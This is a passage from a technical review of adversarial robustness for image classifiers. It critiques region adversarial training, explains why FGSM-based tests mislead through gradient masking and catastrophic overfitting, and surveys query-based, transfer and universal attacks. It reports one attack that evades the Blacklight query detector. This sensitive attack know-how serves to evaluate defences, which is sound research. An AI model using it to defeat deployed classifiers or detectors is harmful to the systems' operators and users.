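If any misclassification counts as a success, aiming for a particular wrong class can waste the attack's step. For example, suppose the two-feature classifier has a third class, $t$. The score of class A exceeds that of class B by $3x_1 - 2x_2 - 0.5$, as before, and exceeds that of class $t$ by $x_1 + 3x_2 - 1$. At the input $(0.6,\ 0.5)$, class A leads B by 0.3 and $t$ by 1.1.

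With a budget of 0.1, ordinary FGSM moves the input to $(0.5,\ 0.6)$, where B leads A by 0.2, so the classifier makes an error. FGSM aimed at $t$ moves the input to $(0.7,\ 0.4)$, where A's lead over $t$ has shrunk only to 0.9 and its lead over B has grown to 0.8. The targeted attack fails and leaves the input further from the boundary between A and B, which ordinary FGSM crosses.

Targeted FGSM caused many errors on the original networks, but rarely the intended ones. It is less suited to testing the retrained networks because retraining focuses on one class.

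Ten classes form 45 pairs, and only nine include $t$. An attack aimed at $t$ tests the boundaries that retraining was meant to strengthen. An attacker who only wants an error can try to make the network label a cat as a dog. If $t$ is "frog", that attack crosses one of the other 36 boundaries, which retraining was less likely to move. Those boundaries may improve too, because the retraining loss penalizes wrong labels on every perturbed image, but an attack aimed at $t$ is a poor test of whether they do.

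Carlini and colleagues recommend running both targeted and untargeted attacks. Targeting each wrong class in turn and keeping whichever attempt succeeds can work better than a single untargeted attack.

The choice of baseline similarly limits the results. In their abstract, Wang and colleagues call classical adversarial training "usually insufficiently strong for an entire network". Testing that claim would require a network trained with PGD, which had been the standard form of sample-by-sample training since 2017, but they compare their method only with FGSM training. Even a clear improvement over FGSM training would not show whether one shared perturbation can replace the many that PGD training computes.

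### Attackers who cannot see the weights

The best reply to these criticisms is that Wang and colleagues never promised white-box robustness. They assume an attacker who can query the network and has some of the training data, but doesn't have the weights. Adversarial examples made on another network are a natural choice for such an attacker. Carlini and colleagues themselves hold that a defence should be judged under its stated threat model, and that an attack that succeeds outside that threat model does not count as breaking the defence.

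But an attacker who can query the retrained network can attack it directly, without gradients. Suppose the attacker sees only the labels from the retrained two-feature classifier, whose score is $2x_1 + 2x_2 - 2$. Starting from $(0.6,\ 0.5)$, they can change both features by the same amount $r$, with four possible combinations of signs. Raising both never changes the label, and raising one while lowering the other leaves the score at 0.2. Lowering both gives a score of $0.2 - 4r$, so the label changes just beyond $r = 0.05$, which is half the budget. The attacker can locate that point to within 0.001 using about ten queries per direction, each halving the remaining interval.

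An image has far too many sign patterns to try them all, so practical attacks search more cleverly. They look for the direction $v$ with the shortest distance to the boundary:

$$g(v) = \min\{\, r > 0 : \hat f(x + r v) \ne y \,\}$$

An attacker can check whether a slightly different direction is better with one query, by going the current distance in that direction. If the label there is wrong, the boundary is closer that way. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, add momentum to this search, so that each step also uses the direction of earlier steps. Their attack needed fewer queries than 13 earlier methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, with the perturbation measured in L2 distance. One version also guides the search with the gradients of substitute models, which an attacker with some training data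 could train.

For L-infinity budgets, an attack called RayS flips the signs of whole blocks of pixels and keeps each flip that brings the boundary closer. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that searches of this type approach the result of white-box FGSM as the number of queries grows. Their own version chooses its first direction from the frequencies present in the image, which requires no queries. It outperformed earlier attacks on both standard and adversarially trained models, and it did not trigger Blacklight, a defence designed to detect suspicious series of queries.

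These attacks are newer than region adversarial training, but strong query attacks already existed when Wang and colleagues ran their tests. *Square Attack* (2019) describes one that uses the model's scores. It changes a randomly placed square of the perturbation and keeps the change if it helps the attack. With a limit of 0.05 per pixel, it succeeded on every image against an undefended ImageNet network, using an average of 73 queries.

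*Square Attack* also did well against defended networks. It reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained MNIST network to 88.25%, close to the 88.13% reached by the best white-box attack. Hiding that network's weights would therefore have given the defender almost no extra protection, although the attack used up to 20,000 queries in each of 50 runs per image. Another MNIST defence, clean logit pairing, had 62.4% accuracy under a single run of white-box PGD but 6.1% under *Square Attack*. Nobody knows whether a network trained on regions near the decision boundary would resist *Square Attack* as well as the first network or as poorly as the second.

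Transfer attacks could also be stronger than the ones in the paper. Carlini and colleagues argue that a defender may keep a small secret, such as a key, but should assume that attackers know the defence method. An attacker who knows about region adversarial training and has some of the data can train a substitute network, retrain it on a TUP, and compute new examples against the retrained network. These examples are likely to transfer better than those from an undefended network. Mądry and colleagues saw a similar effect on CIFAR-10, where examples from a robust copy of their network fooled it more often than examples from an ordinary one.

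On MNIST, an attacker with the same budget as the TUPs would need neither queries nor a substitute. They could send the grey square.

No other group appears to have replicated these results or attacked a region-trained network directly. This lack of independent testing is common for defences of this kind. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that for every ten papers proposing a defence, only one set out to re-evaluate earlier ones.

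## Why does withstanding FGSM prove so little?

If a network still classifies an image correctly after FGSM's single step, either no adversarial example exists within the budget or the step may have missed one. Training can produce either situation. The large FGSM gains after region adversarial training therefore don't establish that a network is robust, because some fragile networks would show them too.

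### How one long step misses a peak

Suppose an attacker moves an image in the direction of the signed gradient, by at most 8 out of 255, against a network with two classes. The loss rises linearly from 0.30 at the original image to 1.60 after a move of 5, then falls linearly to 0.10 at 8. The network gives the correct class a probability of $e^{-L}$, where $L$ is the loss, and it errs when that probability is below 50%.

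| Size of the move | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.30 | 0.82 | 1.34 | 1.60 | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| Probability of the correct class | 74% | 44% | 26% | 20% | 33% | 90% |

The slope of the loss at 0 is positive, so FGSM moves the full 8 and ends at a loss of 0.10, where the network is more confident in the right answer than it was at 0. PGD with steps of 2 fools the network on its first step, then moves on to 4 and 6. At 6 the slope is negative, so PGD steps back to 4 and then keeps alternating between 4 and 6, both of which the network gets wrong.

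FGSM with a budget of 4 would have succeeded too. An attacker who does worse with a larger budget is using a bad attack, because every perturbation allowed under the smaller budget is also allowed under the larger one.

A trainer who relies on FGSM would measure a loss of 0.10 on this image, although the worst loss within the budget is at least 1.60. Further training on the FGSM example will do almost nothing to lower that worst loss.

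### Gradient masking

Training on one-step attacks can create such peaks. As Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, pointed out, the weights affect both the network's answers and the perturbations that FGSM computes. A network can therefore reach a low training loss by resisting strong perturbations or by making FGSM produce weak ones. In the second case,

$$L(\theta, x_{\text{FGSM}}, y)\ \ll\ \max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

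This is a form of gradient masking, in which the gradient no longer leads an attacker to adversarial examples that exist nearby.

Tramèr and colleagues studied an ImageNet network trained on a one-step attack that targets the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. With a budget of 16 out of 256, the same attack caused errors on 26.6% of images, compared with 69.6% for an undefended network of the same design. Examples transferred from a different undefended network caused errors on 36.3%. When the attacker used half the budget for a random step before following the gradient, the error rate was 64.8%, so most of the apparent robustness disappeared.

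The gradients were larger on average than in the undefended network (0.17 against 0.10), but they pointed in the wrong direction. The average cosine between one-step and multi-step perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, fell from 0.13 to 0.02. Since this attack was targeted, the targeted FGSM in Wang and colleagues' tests could have the same problem.

Region adversarial training avoids the feedback that causes this kind of masking. Its perturbation comes from the original network and stays fixed, so retraining cannot weaken it. Tramèr and colleagues proposed a defence on the same principle, which adds adversarial examples computed on other, fixed networks to the training data. For one network design, it cut the worst error rate under transferred attacks from 40.8% to 34.0%. But white-box attacks with several steps, or with a random first step, did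 about as much damage as before.

### Label leaking

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained an ImageNet network on FGSM examples. It classified 76.6% of clean images correctly, and 88.7% of images whose pixel values FGSM had changed by up to 8 out of 255. FGSM was therefore not working as an attack on this network, since it raised accuracy instead of lowering it.

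FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation in one simple, predictable step. Kurakin and colleagues concluded that the network had learned to recognise the perturbation and recover the label from it, which they called label leaking. The effect disappeared with attacks that did not use the correct label or that took many steps. A network trained on the least-likely-class attack had a more believable pattern of results, with 77.3% accuracy on clean images and 73.4% on attacked ones. But it had almost no protection against the many-step version of that attack, scoring 3.0% compared with 1.8% for an undefended network.

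Label leaking can also go unnoticed. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the MNIST network that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on FGSM and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images. The leaking was easy to miss because ordinary errors outnumbered the leaked labels, so accuracy under attack stayed below clean accuracy.

Kurakin and colleagues advise against testing with FGSM computed from true labels. Wang and colleagues' version aims at a chosen class $t$ and does not use the correct label, so label leakage probably doesn't explain their results. Another experiment by Kurakin and colleagues slightly supports Wang and colleagues' results. Training on random noise gave no protection against FGSM (35.0% accuracy at a budget of 8, compared with 37.9% without it), which suggests that a gain under white-box FGSM needs more than exposure to noisy images.

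### Catastrophic overfitting

Networks trained on FGSM often fail suddenly. In one CIFAR-10 run in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020), accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0% around the 23rd epoch, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Anyone tracking only FGSM accuracy would have thought the network had become much more robust.

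Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting in 2020. They also found that starting each perturbation at a random point inside the budget could prevent it at a budget of 8. FGSM training that started at zero ended with 0.00% accuracy under PGD, while a random start gave 44.01% and a slightly longer step raised that to 46.06%. Seven-step PGD training with the same speed-ups reached 50.69%. But with a step of 16, long enough to push every pixel to the edge of the budget, FGSM training again ended with zero accuracy.

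Wong and colleagues argued that training examples must cover the full range of allowed perturbations. From a zero start, FGSM changes each pixel by the maximum or not at all, so training includes no changes in between. When they ran PGD on collapsed networks, it tended to find perturbations between zero and the maximum, as in the one-dimensional example.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's results contradict that explanation. They trained with PGD but forced every pixel change to the maximum, so training again included no intermediate changes. The network reached 50.64% accuracy, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. They also showed that random starts fail at a budget of 10. They argue that a random start helps only because it makes the average perturbation smaller. Shortening the FGSM step from 8 to 7, with no randomness, worked about as well as a random start (45.35% compared with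 45.60%, both with early stopping).

De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) soon found a counterexample to the new explanation. In *Make Some Noise*, they prevented the collapse with stronger noise, even though this made the perturbations larger.

FGSM fails when the gradient changes direction within the perturbation budget, an observation that has held up. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this as the average cosine between the gradients at an image and at a random nearby point, and this average dropped sharply at the collapse. The measurement describes the failure but not why training leads to it. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found the same problem in training with a one-step version of DeepFool, so aiming perturbations at the decision boundary doesn't guard against it.

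### Shortcuts and backdoors

Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, looked for a cause by changing the data. They gave each class its own simple pattern $v(y)$ and added it to every image of that class with strength $\beta$:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \beta\, v(y)$$

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues then trained on FGSM with a budget of 4 or 6 out of 255, where training on ordinary CIFAR-10 does not collapse. Patterns much weaker than the budget made little difference. With much stronger patterns, the network was robust because no attack within the budget could hide them. When the strength was close to the budget, robust accuracy fell to zero. In a run with a strength of 8 and a budget of 6, the network used both the image and the pattern before the collapse, but only the pattern afterwards. They concluded that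 the collapse is a shortcut that lets a network avoid learning harder, more robust features.

The network can supply such a pattern itself. *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2023) computed FGSM perturbations on collapsed networks using wrong labels. Adding one to an image pushed the network towards the wrong label used to compute it, whatever the image showed. The label leak that Kurakin and colleagues found works for wrong labels too. Gui, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm*, similarly found that after a collapse, FGSM perturbations made the network correctly classify most of the images it got wrong without them.

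Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare catastrophic overfitting to a backdoor attack, in which someone plants a small pattern, called a trigger, in the training data so that the network learns to associate it with a class. They propose that FGSM perturbations from a collapsed network contain such triggers, with one trigger shared across the images of each class.

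To test this, they kept a running average of the perturbations for each class and added a term to the training loss that favored perturbations that differed from their class average. If the collapse depends on a shared trigger, the added term should prevent it. The table shows CIFAR-10 results at the end of training, with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

| Training method | FGSM | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack |
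|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from a random start | 76.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The same, with the extra term | 44.2% | 34.0% | 14.8% |
| FGSM started from earlier epochs' perturbations | 80.0% | 11.4% | 0.1% |
| The same, with the extra term | 42.0% | 37.3% | 22.2% |

The two networks that look best under FGSM have essentially no robustness under AutoAttack. The experiment is good evidence about the triggers but not conclusive, since the extra term also changes the gradients in ways unrelated to them. Zhao and colleagues found a second abnormality in collapsed networks, where some weights were far from the average for their layer. Penalising those outliers prevented the collapse in all three runs.

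### Weight drift

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, asks why training does not undo the damage. Pan repeated standard FGSM training on CIFAR-10, saving the weights and their running average every 100 batches. Within 100 batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The network with averaged weights kept a PGD accuracy of 44–46% throughout.

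Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights $\bar w$ to the current weights $w$:

$$w(a) = \bar w + a\,(w-\bar w), \qquad 0 \le a \le 1$$

Along this path, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but for weights saved after the collapse, PGD accuracy fell by 69–77% of its value. The training loss has so little slope that gradient descent barely moves the weights back.

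Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best. A stronger one-step method had collapsed in half its runs without the resets. With them, none of four runs collapsed, and accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45% at a budget of 8. Pan calculates that, with so few runs, the true collapse rate could still be as high as 53%. The remedy fails for plain FGSM training, where the running average eventually drifts too. This steady drift suggests that the weights' movement isn't purely random.

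In their 2026 papers, Zhao and colleagues and Pan agree that the fault is visible in the weights and that acting on the weights can prevent it, but they disagree about what the network gains by collapsing. Zhao and colleagues think it has found an easier way to lower its loss, whereas Pan finds no improvement in the training loss at the collapsed end of the path. The conflict may be smaller than it seems, because Pan trained with label smoothing, which penalises full confidence in the correct class. At the strength used, the loss cannot go below about 1.5, and guessing gives 2.3, so even a large gain in accuracy would lower the loss by only a modest percentage. A collapsed network could rely on triggers and stay collapsed because the path is flat.

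### What a trigger would mean for region adversarial training

If the backdoor account is right, a single class-specific pattern would be a very convenient trigger. In region adversarial training, the shortcut of lowering the score for $t$ whenever $r_t$ is present would be this kind of backdoor, but its trigger would rule out a class instead of selecting one.

FGSM perturbations aimed at $t$ may contain enough of the same pattern to set off this response. The network would then resist FGSM aimed at $t$ but remain easy to fool in other directions. Wang and colleagues' remark that FGSM examples have a completely different pattern does not rule this out, because the triggers made up only a small part of the perturbations in one of the collapsed networks that Zhao and colleagues examined.

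### What a convincing test requires

A sound test begins with white-box PGD against the final weights, run for enough steps. Three steps are too few. During the collapse Pan recorded, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was breaking the network. Ten steps can also be too few. The third network in the table above scored 11.4% with ten steps, 3.7% with fifty and 0.1% under AutoAttack. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used fifty steps and ten random restarts.

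The next test should be AutoAttack, and the FGSM score can be left out. *Preventing Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) omits the FGSM score for collapsed networks because that score gives "a false sense of security". The paper is by a different group from the one behind region adversarial training.

Attacks that do not use the network's gradients are a check on those that do. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists several warning signs: one-step attacks beat many-step ones, attacks without white-box access beat those with it, or random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks missed. Two other warning signs are that a larger perturbation limit does not help the attacker and that an attack with no limit succeeds less than 100% of the time.

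Finally, testing a defence properly requires an attack designed for it. For example, some defences clean up an image before classifying it, using a step that has no usable gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes an attack that runs the clean-up as normal but, when computing gradients, treats it as if it left the image unchanged. This and similar techniques completely defeated six of the seven defences that relied on unusable gradients. PGD training, which the paper also tested, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

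For region adversarial training, an adapted attack would target each wrong class in turn, not only $t$, and search for perturbations that resemble $r_t$ as little as possible. A simpler check, which needs no gradients, is to add $r_t$ to test images of class $t$. The original network should classify these images correctly, because $r_t$ pushes images towards $t$. If the retrained network assigns them to another class, it has learned to treat $r_t$ as a trigger.

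## How do models trained on shared perturbations fare against attacks made for them?

Several groups have trained networks on shared perturbations other than TUPs and then attacked the trained networks directly. Universal adversarial training is the most similar of these methods to region adversarial training, differing mainly in that its shared perturbation keeps changing as the network learns. Shafahi and colleagues published both white-box and transfer results for it.

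### A perturbation that keeps changing

Universal adversarial training puts the maximum outside the average, so the attacker has to choose one perturbation for all images:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta,\, y_i)$$

Training alternates between two updates. For each batch of images $B$, the trainer adds the current perturbation $\delta$ and takes one ordinary step on the weights. The trainer then changes $\delta$ by one FGSM step, using the gradient averaged over the batch:

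$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi\Big(\delta + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\nabla_\delta L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta,\, y_i)\Big)\Big)$$

The perturbation carries over to the next batch, so nobody has to compute one from scratch.

Each step is as long as the whole budget. Suppose the budget is 8 and one pixel of $\delta$ starts at 0. If brightening that pixel raises the average loss, it moves to +8. If the next batch gives the same sign, the step takes the pixel to +16 and the projection brings it back to +8. Once the network has adapted to this change, the sign may flip. The pixel then moves to 0, and to −8 if the following batch gives the same sign. A reversal can therefore take only two batches, and the CIFAR-10 training ran for 80,000 batches of 128 images.

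Mummadi and colleagues doubted that a perturbation updated in this way could keep up with the changing weights, but Shafahi and colleagues offer some evidence that it can. They compared the network's accuracy just before and just after each update of $\delta$. If the update doesn't affect accuracy, the method amounts to ordinary training on shifted images. Of the three update rules they tried, FGSM lowered accuracy the most, while a plain gradient step caused no visible drop. Region adversarial training does not include an update of $\delta$.

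Shafahi and colleagues then attacked CIFAR-10 networks of the same design at a budget of 8 out of 255, computing every attack against the finished network. Their PGD attack took 20 steps of size 2.

| Training method | Clean images | Universal attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| FGSM | 91.4% | 51.0% | 95.2% | 0.0% |
| Universal | 93.5% | 91.8% | 37.3% | 17.2% |
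| PGD (seven steps) | 87.3% | 86.1% | 56.2% | 45.8% |

The universally trained network did best under the universal attack, where it lost less than 2 points of its clean accuracy. Its lead over the PGD-trained network there came from higher clean accuracy, since the PGD-trained network lost only about 1 point. Under FGSM, the universally trained network lost 56 points and the PGD-trained network lost 31. Under PGD, they lost 76 and 41.

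Still, 17.2% is better than the 0.0% from both ordinary and FGSM training. Training on one shared perturbation can therefore give some protection against attacks that compute a separate perturbation for each image. Wang and colleagues claim this kind of carry-over for region adversarial training. A stronger attack than 20-step PGD might reduce the protection further.

Universal training raised accuracy under white-box FGSM by 24 points, about half the average gain that Wang and colleagues reported on CIFAR-10 with a frozen perturbation. A frozen perturbation is unlikely to train a network better than a perturbation that keeps adapting. Their gain was probably larger because their FGSM test was easier, since it aimed at one class and may have used examples made against the original network. The networks and budgets also differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

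### The choice of update rule

Shafahi and colleagues also trained a network using ADAM, an optimiser that scales each step using averages of earlier gradients, to update the perturbation. This network was about as accurate under the universal attack as the one in the table, which used the FGSM update (91.6% against 91.8%), and slightly more accurate on clean images (94.3% against 93.5%). Under white-box PGD, it was much less accurate (2.57% against 17.21%).

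A high score against universal perturbations is therefore poor evidence of robustness to attacks on individual images. Full-budget steps make $\delta$ depend heavily on the last few batches, which may expose the network to a wider range of perturbations during training. This variety could explain the difference, but Shafahi and colleagues, who describe their perturbation as "mini-batch universal", did not test whether it does.

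They had similar success against universal attacks on ImageNet, at a budget of 10. Under a universal attack, universal training raised the accuracy of AlexNet, an early image network, from 3.9% to 42.0%, and that of the much deeper ResNet-101 from 7.2% to 74.4%. They report no attacks on individual images for either network, so only the CIFAR-10 results indicate how far this robustness extends.

### Transferred examples reverse the ranking

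Shafahi and colleagues also made PGD examples against each CIFAR-10 network and tested them on the others. In the table below, "other hardened network" means the PGD-trained network in the first row and the universally trained network in the second.

| Network under test | Clean images | Examples from the ordinary network | Examples from the other hardened network | White-box PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
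| Universally trained | 93.5% | 90.0% | 70.4% | 17.2% |
| PGD-trained | 87.3% | 84.1% | 76.3% | 45.8% |

On adversarial examples transferred from the ordinary network, universal training beats PGD training by about 6 points. But it was already about 6 points ahead on clean images, and the transferred examples lowered each network's accuracy by only 3 to 4 points, so the test mostly measured clean accuracy. PGD training does better on examples from a hardened network, and it leads by nearly 29 points under a white-box attack.

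A network can do well on transferred examples without any white-box robustness. Shafahi and colleagues trained a network on FGSM with a random start. It correctly classified 71.5% of the examples transferred from the ordinary network, but 0.0% of those made by white-box PGD.

This is a serious problem for any claim that relies on old adversarial examples. If Wang and colleagues tested retrained networks on PGD and C&W examples made against the original networks, as they probably did, they could have seen the same gains whether the retrained networks were substantially robust or not robust at all. Such tests also make comparisons between defences less reliable, because a defence can score higher simply by losing less accuracy on clean inputs.

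Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found a similar reversal on ImageNet. They made adversarial examples on four small networks and tested them on eight larger ones, using an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each. The table gives the tested networks' average accuracy at a budget of 16.

| Source of the examples | Ordinary networks under test | Adversarially trained networks under test |
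|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained networks | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Adversarial training appears to help in the first row and hurt in the second. The perturbation budget was twice the usual one, which may partly explain the low accuracies, but it was the same in both rows. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarially trained networks learn similar features and so share weaknesses.

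Shafahi and colleagues also found that adversarially training the network used to make the examples can strengthen a transfer attack. Examples made on the universally trained network reduced the other networks' average accuracy to 35.4%, compared with 74.9% for examples made on the ordinary network. Examples made on the PGD-trained network reduced it only to 72.3%, so they were hardly more effective than those made on the ordinary network.

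### Between one perturbation and many

Mummadi and colleagues tried a middle ground between universal and PGD training, which they call shared adversarial training. They split each batch into groups of $s$ images and run PGD to find one perturbation per group. Let $R_s$ be the average loss when every group of size $s$ receives its own worst perturbation. Then

$$R_1 \ge R_2 \ge R_4 \ge \dots \ge R_{\text{all}}$$

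Here $R_1$ is the loss that PGD training is designed to lower, and $R_{\text{all}}$ is the loss under the worst universal perturbation. The order holds if each group combines two groups of the next smaller size, because the perturbation chosen for the whole group can also be applied to each half.

Because the images in a group share one perturbation, increasing the loss on one image can mean a lower loss on another. Suppose a group has two images and the network has two classes. One perturbation gives losses of 5.0 and 0.1, so the network misclassifies only the first image. Another gives a loss of 1.2 on each image, which means the network assigns the correct class a probability of 30% and misclassifies both. An attack that maximises the average loss would choose the first perturbation (2.55 against 1.2), although it causes fewer errors.

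Mummadi and colleagues solve this by capping each image's loss at $-\log 0.2$, or about 1.61. The first perturbation's average loss then falls to about 0.85, which is lower than the second's. Shafahi and colleagues use the same kind of cap when they compute universal attacks.

Mummadi and colleagues measured robustness by attacking each CIFAR-10 network after training and finding the smallest size limit at which a universal perturbation caused errors on 75% of images. The limit was 14.9 out of 255 for an ordinary network. Shared training in groups of 64 raised it to 22.7 with no loss of clean accuracy. The limit reached 44.1 for a network with a clean accuracy of about 90%, compared with 93.3% for the ordinary network.

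Standard adversarial training, which uses groups of one, was only about 5 units behind at the same clean accuracy. Mummadi and colleagues call it surprisingly effective, though the inequality is a reason to expect this result.

Shared training also has a drawback, which appeared in Mummadi and colleagues' experiment on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes in which the network labels every pixel as road, pedestrian and so on. They compared two hardened networks that did about equally well on clean scenes. In the targeted attacks, the attacker tried to make the network output the labels of a completely different scene. The table gives the smallest perturbation, out of 255, that they found for each successful attack.

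| Attack | Undefended | Standard adversarial training | Shared adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal, targeted | 19.9 | 62.5 | 111.7 |
| Universal, untargeted | 8.5 | 25 | 47.8 |
| Separate for each image, targeted | about 3 | 11 | 5.9 |

Compared with standard training, shared training nearly doubled the size of the universal perturbation an attacker needed, but roughly halved the size needed to attack a single image. Mummadi and colleagues used a perturbation budget of 30 for shared training and 8 for standard training, because those settings gave similar performance on clean scenes. The weaker result on single images is more striking because shared training used the much larger budget.

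They attribute the difference to what each kind of perturbation can do to an image. An attacker who knows the image can add signs of the target scene and also weaken what is already there, for example by blurring the edges of a windowsill. A shared perturbation cannot erase edges whose position the attacker doesn't know, so it has to add strong patterns. Training on shared perturbations therefore teaches a network to resist added patterns but exposes it less to weakened features. They base this explanation on the perturbations for one scene, not on a separate experiment.

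If this explanation is right, it also applies to region adversarial training. A "frog" TUP has to add frog-like patterns to thousands of different images. An attack on one photograph of a cat could instead weaken the features that identify the cat, and retraining on the TUP does little to train the model against that kind of attack.

### One perturbation per class

Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, noticed that a universal perturbation harms some classes more than others. In one CIFAR-10 network, it even increased accuracy on birds. They therefore gave each class its own perturbation, added it to every training image of that class, and updated all the perturbations along with the weights. This method chooses the perturbation by the image's true class, whereas region adversarial training chooses it by the class that the attacker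 wants the network to output.

The table shows their results for a large CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 8.

| Training method | Clean images | Universal attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 20.2% |
| PGD | 86.8% | 86.1% |
| Universal | 94.4% | 89.8% |
| Class-wise universal | 94.9% | 94.8% |

The class-wise network lost only 0.1 points under attack. Its gain over universal training was smaller on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes (74.0% compared with 71.8%), and larger on ten ImageNet classes (90.4% compared with 81.3%).

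Universal attacks lowered the PGD-trained network's accuracy by 0.7 points and the universally trained network's by 4.6. These figures, from Benz and colleagues, suggest that PGD training is not the least robust of the three methods to universal attacks, although the paper concludes that it is. PGD training has the lowest score in the table because it started from the lowest clean accuracy.

Benz and colleagues report no FGSM or PGD attacks on individual images. These tests are especially important for class-wise training, where each perturbation appears only on images of one class, so a network could learn to infer the label from the perturbation. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues showed that class-specific patterns can cause catastrophic overfitting in FGSM training. Constantly updating the perturbations may protect against this, because any pattern that reveals the correct label lowers the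 loss, and the next update is designed to raise it. But a near-perfect score under universal attack is not enough to tell whether the updates provide this protection.

### Frozen perturbations

Methods that fix their perturbations in advance are more like region adversarial training, and they have done worse. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained an ImageNet network on ten precomputed universal perturbations, a newly computed one still changed the label of 76.2% of images. They then computed ten more perturbations against the retrained network and trained it on those, but the next new perturbation changed 80.0% of labels. Further rounds did not help either.

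Their procedure was more careful than region adversarial training in two ways. It used ten perturbations instead of one, and it scaled the perturbation for each image to the smallest multiple that fooled the network. They found that adding the perturbation at full strength, as Wang and colleagues do, made overfitting more likely.

*Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) treats defence as a repeated game. In each round, the attacker computes a new universal perturbation against the current classifier and adds it to a growing collection. The classifier then trains on a random mixture of the whole collection. Earlier perturbations stay fixed as the classifier changes.

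Mummadi and colleagues tested versions of both procedures on CIFAR-10, running the first for five rounds and the second for 45 passes through the data. Standard and shared adversarial training both gave better combinations of clean accuracy and robustness to new universal perturbations than either procedure. Adding new perturbations periodically was apparently not enough to match methods that compute them for every batch.

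A more recent method freezes the network that generates the perturbations instead of the perturbations themselves. *The Power of Many* (2025) is by Wang, Li and colleagues, a different group from the one that developed region adversarial training. They train a second network, the generator, to perturb any image it receives. The generator trains by attacking a classifier, whose weights they reset at random at the start of every pass so that the generator cannot specialise in one set of weights. They then freeze the generator and use it to alter the training images of the final classifier.

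On CIFAR-10, the method scored 92.3% on clean images, 54.6% under white-box FGSM and 48.8% under PGD. These results came from combining it with two standard ways of varying training images and with softened labels, which train the network to be less than fully confident. If those figures were reliable, a frozen source of perturbations could rival PGD training while losing much less clean accuracy.

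There is reason to doubt these results, because the same combination without the generator scored 33.6% under PGD even though that network never trained on adversarial perturbations. Ordinary networks usually score close to zero, so the softened labels or image changes may have caused gradient masking.

The PGD-trained network's scores in the comparison are also odd. It scored 68.0% under PGD and 49.0% under FGSM, so the one-step attack did more damage than the ten-step one. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute the high PGD score to training on the same attack. But Shafahi and colleagues' network was also trained on PGD, and it did worse under PGD than under FGSM, as one would expect. The PGD test in *The Power of Many* was probably weak, but the paper includes no AutoAttack results that could confirm this.

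### Old and new attacks on a repaired network

In *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025) directly compare old and new universal attacks on the same defended networks. They observe that a targeted universal perturbation makes activity in a network's late layers unusually concentrated, with a few features dominating. They measure this concentration as low entropy, since entropy is highest when activity is evenly spread. Based on this, their defence alters clean images to lower the entropy, without computing a universal perturbation, and retrains the network to classify the altered images correctly.

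Sun and colleagues first tested each repaired network on perturbations made against the original network. They then ran the same attack, with the same settings and target classes, on the repaired network itself. The table gives the share of images classified as the attacker's target class.

| Network and data | Old perturbation, before repair | Old perturbation, after repair | New perturbation, after repair |
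|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 71.4% | 0.2% | 11.5% |
| VGG19, ImageNet | 70.1% | 7.7% | 28.8% |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 58.4% | 0.4% | 5.8% |
| MobileNet, sign-language letters | 99.7% | 0.4% | 17.4% |
| ShuffleNetV2, everyday objects | 84.2% | 1.8% | 40.9% |
| ResNet50, satellite images | 78.4% | 4.8% | 36.9% |

On average, the new perturbations succeeded about nine times as often as the old ones (23.6% against 2.6%). The repair still made universal attacks harder, since the new perturbations succeeded much less often than the old ones had on the original networks. But testing only the old perturbations would have made the problem seem almost solved.

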